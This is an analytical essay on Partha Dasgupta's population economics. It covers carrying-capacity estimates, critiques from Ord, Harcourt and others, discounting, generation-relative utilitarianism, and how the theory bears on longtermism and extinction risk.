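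Earth4All, a group that models paths to sustainable development, argues that consumption by the richest 10%, rather than population size, is the main reason humanity is breaching planetary limits. In reply to this kind of argument, Dasgupta calculates that if the 1.5 billion people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, halved their average income from $40,000 to $20,000, the ratio of demand to sustainable supply would fall only from 1.6 to 1.2. This is a strong reply to the view that moderate restraint in rich countries would be enough. It is weaker against Earth4All, because national averages don't show how much the very rich consume, and it doesn't show that reducing births would close the gap any faster.

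### What the footprint leaves out, and what technology could change

The ratio of footprint to regeneration rose from 1 in the late 1960s to about 1.7 in 2019. The footprint adds together very different demands. The largest is carbon, counted as the area of forest needed to absorb people's emissions. A switch to clean energy could therefore remove much of the measured overshoot without any fall in population or income, which is a serious problem for reading the ratio as a limit on the number of people. But the ratio can also understate overshoot, because it can miss damage that has no obvious equivalent in land. Götmark reports in *Partha Dasgupta's new book is a must read* that Dasgupta considers 1.7 a serious underestimate. Dasgupta and colleagues insist that their own figures are crude.

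All these estimates hold technology fixed. In the 2017 method, doubling α would double the sustainable population at any given income. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate that α grew by 3.5% a year between 1992 and 2014. To close the gap by 2030 with economic growth as usual, α would have to grow by 10% a year. Even with no economic growth and almost no further damage to the biosphere, it would have to grow by 5.5% a year.

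Much of this is due to the deadline. If output and the biosphere's regeneration both stayed constant, 3.5% annual growth in α would close a gap of 1.7 in about fifteen years. On recent trends, the gap would never close at that rate, because output grows by 3.4% a year and regeneration shrinks by 1.2% a year.

Dasgupta answers technological optimists by arguing that inventors economise on what costs money. While nature is free, they will save labour and machinery and use nature wastefully. He allows that our descendants might live better than the average person does now if people had to pay for nature's services at something like their social worth. His argument about the direction of invention is persuasive, but it also means that the estimate of 3.3 billion people is for a world that keeps its present prices. He describes the exercise less as a prescription than as a sign of how fast we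 have overstrained nature.

Pfeiffer and Šteko point to a related difficulty by quoting a World Bank comparison, in which replacing America's SUVs with fuel-efficient cars would nearly offset the emissions from supplying electricity to 1.6 billion more people. Dasgupta measures consumption in money, so a switch to smaller, cheaper cars would look like a fall in living standards even if the drivers were just as well off.

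### What additional people contribute

The carrying-capacity estimates mainly measure the burden that people impose. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, argues that the benefits deserve the same attention. A song or a medical discovery, unlike a hammer, can benefit everyone, so it is worth more in a larger world. More people also produce more such things. Ord also counts the value of the lives themselves. Fewer than a billion people have ever lived in Britain and Ireland, and he thinks it would have been a great loss if none of them had existed, even if the rest of the world had gone on unchanged. He claims only that nobody has fully weighed the benefits against the burdens, not that the world has too few people.

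Ord also distinguishes soft limits, which people reach if they carry on as usual, from hard limits, which remain after every available change in technology and behaviour. The world is close to a soft limit on food but far from the hard limit, because it uses so much land for meat. Dasgupta's estimate of 3.5 billion people is a soft limit. Whether to call the excess overpopulation or overconsumption is partly a choice of words. Ord notes that even a world of two people would count as overpopulated if one of them demanded everything.

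Eden and Kuruc (2023) include both effects in one model, in which a larger population leaves each person less of a renewable resource but produces more ideas. They find that, at current population levels, a larger population would raise long-run income per head, and that the optimum population is plausibly quite large. They weigh the two effects using the share of national income that goes to natural resources. Dasgupta would object that a service with no price earns no income, and the services he worries about most have no price. If those services matter as much as he thinks, the method understates the harm from a larger population.

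Hilary Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, shows that the usual climate argument for a smaller population is incomplete. Peak warming depends almost entirely on the total carbon dioxide that people ever emit, and hardly at all on when they emit it. If the population were halved but the same total number of people eventually lived, spread over twice as many years and with the same lifetime emissions, warming would peak at about the same level.

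Greaves still concludes, tentatively, that a smaller population would help. Sunlight and wind arrive at a fixed rate per year, so fewer people at a time could meet more of their needs without fossil fuels. Slower warming would also give species more time to move. Trees migrate about 1 km a decade and rodents about 12 km, while the climate zones they depend on could easily shift 10 to 20 km. Dasgupta, who thinks it a mistake to reduce the environmental problem to climate, could argue more directly that forests and fisheries regenerate by the year, so spreading the same number of people over more years lowers the annual harvest, as his model requires.

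Population growth is also slowing. Boston University's *Population and the Environment* (2025), drawing on the United Nations' 2024 projections, puts the world population at 8.2 billion in 2025. It projects that population will peak by 2030 in the more developed countries and around 2084 in the less developed. Bradshaw and colleagues expect a higher and earlier peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion in the late 2060s or 2070s if current trends hold.

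In *Population Overshoot*, Dasgupta and Dasgupta argue that falling fertility is not enough, because the biosphere responds to people's total demand on it, not to how fast that demand is growing. This is plainly right in the stock model, since a population that has just peaked is making its largest demand yet, unless consumption or technology has changed. But a population with fertility permanently below replacement would fall to 3.5 billion and keep falling, and the estimates include no account of what would stop it there. Ord suggests that nearly everyone would agree that a world of fewer than a billion people had too few.

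### Births, rights and other people's choices

The Dasguptas' argument about rights starts from the environmental externality. Parents decide how many children to have, but each child draws on an unpriced biosphere, which harms other people, including future people. In *Global Warming and the Population Externality*, Bohn and Stuart (2011) calculate this harm for a world with a cap on emissions, where each additional person reduces the amount everyone else can emit. They find that a tax on having a child would have to be substantial to match the harm.

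The Dasguptas do not propose such a tax. They conclude that a couple's right to choose the size of its family cannot "trump all competing interests", because the people harmed by that choice have rights too. This means the right is not absolute, but it doesn't follow that anyone may override it. They say the externality arises because people treat much of the biosphere as a free good. If governments priced it properly, much of the conflict between rights would disappear without any limit on births. And if Ord is right about ideas, a birth also brings benefits that parents don't take into account, so the net effect on others could be positive.

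A second externality arises because people influence each other's preferences. Barrett, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Social dimensions of fertility behavior and consumption patterns in the Anthropocene* that couples' choices about family size and consumers' choices about spending depend on what others do. Suppose every couple in a village wants as many children as its neighbours have. If every couple has five, none wants to be the first to have two, even if all of them would be happier if two were normal.

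In such a village, a survey that asked women how many children they wanted would miss part of the need for contraception. The Dasguptas describe a poor woman with iron deficiency who is compelled to have sex and bear children. She needs contraception for her own sake, but her answer to the survey may not reveal it. That is one reason they think governments undervalue family planning. The practical position of Barrett and colleagues is much milder than the claim about rights might suggest. They prefer social change from the bottom up to government intervention from the top down, and so reject the ecologist Garrett Hardin's call for people to give up the freedom to breed.

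Harcourt, writing as a feminist political ecologist, thinks the whole framing is wrong. She objects that Dasgupta imagines a single world with no countries and no diversity of peoples. She argues that participants in such debates overlook how mining, timber and agribusiness create scarcity, and that they treat women as "sexual stewards" who should manage their fertility for everyone else's good. Reproductive justice, as she describes it, covers clean water, land and safety as well as the choice of whether to have children. She also objects that Dasgupta puts real-world questions into equations but does not translate the answers back into those terms.

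Dasgupta defends the estimates by saying that he only wants a sense of the numbers, and the 2017 paper disclaims both forecasts and policy recommendations. Harcourt is right that this does not keep the numbers out of politics. Cafaro, writing for a group that campaigns on overpopulation, treats the range from "Birth and Death" as confirming that humanity is already grossly overpopulated. Harcourt's objection is weaker against the model itself, which she says she is not in a position to assess. A world with fairer access to land could still take more from the biosphere than it regenerates.

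In their commentaries in the book, Solow asks how population policy should fit with the distribution of income and wealth, and Stiglitz asks what policies should follow. Population policy alone will not keep the footprint below dangerous thresholds, according to Barrett's commentary (p. 192), though Harcourt attributes this remark to Maskin. These criticisms are fair because everyone in Dasgupta's model is identical, so it cannot show who should have fewer children, who should consume less, or who should pay.

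Cafaro objects that the model counts only human well-being, so the loss of a species matters only if it leaves people with less to use. Dasgupta told him that the model's assumptions were deliberately minimal, to show that people should limit their numbers even if they care only about themselves. Cafaro thinks people should leave some of the Earth's capacity to other species, but he leaves open how much. He uses the biologist E.O. Wilson's proposal of one half as an example. This would halve the population estimates, to between 0.25 and 2.5 billion, because in Dasgupta's production function half the resources support half as many people at the same standard of living.

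## Discounting, human extinction and the value of the far future

Keeping the population small enough for the biosphere to support indefinitely mainly benefits people who live later. The case for doing so therefore depends on how much their well-being counts relative to ours. Economists usually approach this by choosing a discount rate, the annual rate at which they reduce the weight of later gains and losses.

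### Richer, uncertain, or merely later

A benefit may deserve less weight in the future because the people who receive it will be richer and need it less, because they may never exist, or simply because it comes later. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, derives the standard formula:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, δ is the discount rate for well-being itself, and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. As in the earlier examples, η measures how sharply the well-being curve bends.

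Suppose δ = 0 and η = 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, r is 4%, and preventing a loss of $100 fifty years from now is worth about $14 today. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, r is −2%, and preventing the same loss is worth more than $270, because the loss would fall on people poorer than we are.

This is why a shrinking biosphere matters for discounting. Economists tend to assume that growth will continue, but if overuse of nature eventually lowers living standards, a discount rate based on recent growth could even have the wrong sign. Recent consumption may also show little sign of the coming decline. In the earlier fishery example, the yearly catch stays the same until the stock runs out, so g is zero until just before the collapse.

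The risk of extinction enters through δ. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, the expected well-being of later people falls by 0.1% for each year further into the future. The economist Nicholas Stern used this figure in his 2006 review of climate change. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the method suits only risks that the policy being assessed doesn't affect. If a policy changes the risk of extinction, its assessment should count all the well-being at stake.

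Discounting well-being merely because it comes later is much harder to defend. In 2008 Dasgupta recommended a δ close to zero and an η of 2 to 3. The climate economist William Nordhaus had used a δ of 3%. At the growth rate Stern forecast, Nordhaus's δ makes a loss a century from now count for about a seventeenth as much as it does on Stern's figures.

Dasgupta is less firm in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), where he thinks it unwise to fix δ before checking what it implies. In a simple model of an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, consumption under the best plan declines to zero if δ is positive but can rise indefinitely if δ = 0. But if investment always earns 5% a year, Stern's values (δ = 0.1% and η = 1) imply that a society should save 98% of its output. Kenneth Arrow thought such reasoning placed an "unacceptable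 strain on the present generation".

That is a serious objection to Stern's combination of values, but raising η resolves it without favouring anyone for being born early. With δ = 0, the best saving rate in the same model is 1/η, or 50% when η is 2 and 33% when it is 3. Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved that a ranking of infinite streams of well-being must discount if it is continuous and counts every improvement as better. Their theorem doesn't require a positive δ if the future is finite, however long.

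### A succession of generations

Dasgupta's weight on potential people differs from δ because it depends on whether someone exists yet, and not directly on when they live. Arrow proposed something similar in 1999, with each generation giving equal weight to all later ones and more to itself. In 2008 Dasgupta declined to use this because he thought such partiality belonged to private choices, and climate policy is a public one. By 2016 he had built it into a theory of population. Having children is a choice of both kinds, which he describes in the book's preface as "so private in motivation and so public in its consequences" (quoted by Harcourt).

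In the book's third model, an indefinite succession of generations lives on a finite flow of resources. Each generation chooses only the size of the next one, because later generations will decide the size of those that follow. Its best choice depends on what it expects them to do, so Dasgupta treats these choices as a game between generations. He looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation makes its best choice given the choices of the others.

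Maskin agrees with everything here except the use of Nash equilibrium. If the present generation changed its decision, later generations would probably change theirs, so the present generation shouldn't treat their choices as fixed. He recommends subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each generation works out how its successors would respond to every option. Suppose people today are deciding whether to have 4 billion children or 5 billion. With Nash reasoning, they expect 4 billion grandchildren either way. But 5 billion children might find the world crowded and have only 3 billion of their own.

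Whether this matters depends on how the lower weight applies to grandchildren. It might apply once, so that children and all later descendants each count for θ. Or it might compound, so that children count for θ, grandchildren for θ², and so on.

Another example that is not from the book shows the difference. Suppose everyone lives for two periods, as a child and then as an adult, and all the people alive share an output of 100 equally. Well-being in each period is 1 − 1/c, as before. If each generation takes the sizes of later generations as fixed, the number of people alive settles at 400θ/(1 + 6θ + w), where w is the weight on grandchildren (θ or θ²). The last two columns of the table show what 10,000 later generations, all equal in size and well-being, would be worth to the present one.

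| θ | People alive, single weight | People alive, compounded weight | Value of 10,000 generations, single weight | Value of 10,000 generations, compounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 50 | 9,000 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 47 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.11 |

The two versions give nearly the same optimum population at any one time but vastly different values for the whole future. With a compounded weight, that value approaches a limit of θ/(1 − θ) generations, however long humanity lasts.

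Maskin's correction also makes no difference in this example if the weight is compounded, because successive generations then agree about how to trade off the interests of their descendants. With a single weight they disagree, and today's adults would like more grandchildren than their children will choose to have. When θ is ½, four extra children would lead their generation to have three fewer children of its own, if later numbers stayed fixed. Adults who foresee this have a reason to have slightly fewer children.

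Neither Dasgupta's 2016 abstract nor Maskin's commentary specifies whether the book applies a single weight to all future people or compounds it with each generation. The reasoning behind the weight favours a single one. Replacement, the case of saving a dying person or creating a new one, relies on the difference between people who exist and people who don't, and neither a future great-grandchild nor a child not yet conceived exists. Compounding needs another reason, such as kinship. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, defends this kind of partiality for decisions that concern the global community as a whole. The next generation consists of our children collectively, and later ones are more and more distantly related to us. But this discount depends on kinship, so it would still apply if everyone already existed.

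### What extinction would cost the living

"Birth and Death" ends with a section on existential risks. Its closing paragraph reappears almost word for word in Dasgupta's later book *On Natural Capital* (US edition 2026), from which Literary Hub published an excerpt. There he distinguishes extinction risks that people create, through carbon emissions and the loss of biodiversity, from natural ones like the event that killed the dinosaurs. He thinks the human-made risks are morally graver because we would be responsible for them. He may be right about blame, but our responsibility doesn't make the loss any larger. If people could cheaply deflect an asteroid and chose not to, they would be responsible for that extinction too.

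On the total view, the loss from human extinction is the well-being of everyone who would have lived. Dasgupta finds this measure "cold and impersonal" on its own and turns to the writer Jonathan Schell. According to The New York Review of Books, Schell argued in a 1982 series of *New Yorker* articles that nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make human life impossible. Such a war would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from existing, which he called a second death.

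Dasgupta is most interested in Schell's claim that people alive now would lose something if they learned that nobody would come after them. Artists assume their work will have later audiences, and without them it has no lasting place. Dasgupta extends the point to people who never create anything for the public. Parents pass on family stories, rituals and values, partly for their children's sake and partly because they want those things to survive. On this view, our descendants give our lives a value that mortality would otherwise take away.

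Dasgupta has a good reason for bringing in the family. If people thought only of the costs of raising children, each might leave the task to others, and the artist's future audience would never exist. The wish to hand something down gives people a personal motive to have children.

Scheffler, whose prerogative Dasgupta had already adapted, makes a similar argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies early, yet people lose interest in many of their normal activities. Scheffler takes this to show how much we depend on other people living after us, even if they aren't our own descendants. His argument applies more easily to childless people than Dasgupta's account of parenthood does. The novel is imperfect evidence, though, because its characters also hoard goods out of fear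 that no younger people will look after them in old age.

This loss would count even if potential people had no weight at all, so it is a useful addition to Dasgupta's theory. But the loss doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the future. An artist may need an audience for some centuries, but the painting probably gains little today from people a million years from now. So the argument gives the living a strong reason to want successors, without giving them a reason to treat the number of future lives as overwhelmingly important.

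Dasgupta also describes each generation as a trustee of what it inherits, including produced goods, nature, culture and morals. It accepts these assets from the previous generation on the understanding that it will adapt them as circumstances and knowledge change, and pass them to the next generation on the same terms. In the 2016 abstract he presents this as a result of Generation-Relative Utilitarianism, not as a separate principle.

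Trusteeship is a good model for the biosphere, since a trustee may live on the income but shouldn't run down the capital. It is less useful for deciding population size, because the same forests and fisheries could pass to three billion heirs or six billion, though the smaller group would have twice as much each. A trustee may also replace some assets with others, and trusteeship alone doesn't determine how much knowledge or machinery would make up for a lost forest.

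Dasgupta thinks the loss of species matters for reasons beyond their usefulness to people, and that neither the welfare nor the rights of individual animals can explain why. He argues that a full justification for preserving species also depends on how we see ourselves, and on whether we could live comfortably with having destroyed an entire habitat for "some immediate gratification". He calls this the intrinsic value of nature. It is an odd basis for intrinsic value, because people who felt comfortable destroying a habitat would seem to have no reason not to. Dasgupta could reply that he means informed desires, but then he needs to explain why better information would make everyone care.

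### The longtermist argument

Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many decisions. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A good life adds the same value whenever someone lives it, whether or not that person already exists.
2. The future could contain vastly more good lives than the present.
3. People alive now can affect whether those lives happen, especially by reducing the risk of extinction.
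4. Reducing that risk therefore often does more good than helping people alive today.

Dasgupta presents a theory of potential people, considers limits on resources and gives an account of extinction. The links to longtermism described below come mostly from other writers, or from applying his theory to their figures.

Generation-Relative Utilitarianism counts potential people for less than existing people, but applying a single lower weight hardly weakens the case for prioritizing the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume 10²⁴ expected future lives and calculate that $100 spent on preventing engineered pandemics and similar threats saves about 200 million of them. This counts as 100 million lives at a weight of 0.5, and 2 million at 0.01, the lowest weight Dasgupta tries. The same $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves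 about 0.02 of a life.

Compounding reverses the comparison. If each generation contains 8 billion people and θ is 0.5, the entire future is worth 8 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that $100 lowers the chance of extinction by about 2 in 10¹⁶, so it would save the equivalent of only 0.000003 lives, even counting everyone alive today. At θ = 0.9 the figure is 0.000016, still far below 0.02. Preventing extinction could still be a good cause if the chance of success were higher, but its value would no longer depend on an astronomical number of descendants. The strength of the book's challenge to longtermism therefore depends almost entirely on whether the weight compounds, and the case of Replacement supports the weaker challenge, in which it does not.

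Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2025) that a typical species lasts about a million years, and that the Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. But if the risk of extinction stayed at Stern's 0.1% a year, humanity would last only another 1,000 years on average. The astronomical totals therefore require the risk to fall a long way and stay low.

Dasgupta's resource limits cap the number of people alive at one time, but the total over time may still be very large. Ten billion people for 500 years would amount to 5 trillion person-years, whereas three billion for 10,000 years would amount to 30 trillion. If the larger population did shorten human history in this way, a longtermist who accepts the total view should want a smaller one now. Maskin comes close to this when he describes Dasgupta as arguing for fewer people "if humanity is to have a long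 and happy future". But the footprint estimates measure how many people the biosphere can support, not how likely overuse is to cause extinction. A population could overshoot, become much poorer and smaller, and still survive.

Beard and Kaczmarek draw the most direct link between the book and existential risk. They wrote their paper at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose management board Dasgupta chaired. They use Replacement to argue that well-being should count for less the later it comes, on the grounds that the further ahead we look, the more likely it is that a person's existence depends on what we do now. This is a weak reason for a discount that keeps growing, because after a few generations nearly everyone is a potential person, and someone born in 500 years is as much a potential person as someone born in 2,000.

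They also argue from fairness that we should concentrate somewhat on the present. Only people alive now can help the present generation, while future people can receive help from us and from one another. If we cared equally about everyone, future people would therefore receive more care in total.

Yet they think we should try hard to prevent extinction. Time preference greatly reduces the importance of tiny changes to a distant future. Without it, losing 0.01% of well-being 100,000 years from now could matter as much as losing half of today's. Extinction is different because it removes everything at once, and they conclude that time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing it.

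Whether discounting reduces the value of the future only slightly depends on the rate, which Beard and Kaczmarek don't specify. At a constant 1% a year, an unending future at today's level of well-being is worth only 100 years of the present. Losing it would still be terrible, and extinction would also kill everyone alive, so they are right that discounting doesn't make survival unimportant. But a future worth 100 years can't support the claim that it outweighs nearly everything else.

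Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) accept the ethical premise that all good lives count equally, but question the assumption that extinction is uniquely bad for long-run population. Their chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, is about longtermism, not Dasgupta's book. For each threat, they divide the proportion of lives lost in the long run by the proportion lost in the short run. This ratio is exactly 1 for extinction, since everyone is lost in both. It would be lower for other threats if humanity always recovered from them.

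In a Malthusian model, resources cap the population and any spare income leads to more births. Humanity therefore recovers from a plague that kills half of all people, because the survivors have more land each and their numbers climb back to the old ceiling. But a permanent loss of resources lowers the ceiling. If 1% of resources disappear for good, every later generation is 1% smaller, which on the total view is the same expected loss of future lives as a 1% chance of extinction. Protecting or expanding resources can therefore matter as much as preventing extinction, even to a strict longtermist.

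This comes closer to Dasgupta's concerns than the usual longtermist focus on extinction, because damage to the biosphere matters in the long run even if nobody expects it to cause extinction. But in Dasgupta's model, unlike the Malthusian one, people choose how many children to have, so they could use extra resources to live better instead of having more children. The Malthusian model also fits modern evidence poorly, since fertility has generally fallen as incomes have risen.

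Alexandrie and Eden get a similar result without a fixed ceiling. If a war destroyed half the population and half the capital, wages and wealth per head would stay the same. In standard economic models, people would then have as many children each as before, and the population would remain half what it would otherwise have been. This result assumes that the economy works equally well at any scale. If larger populations produce more ideas, as Ord argues, the survivors would be poorer than the model predicts, and their fertility might also differ from its prediction.
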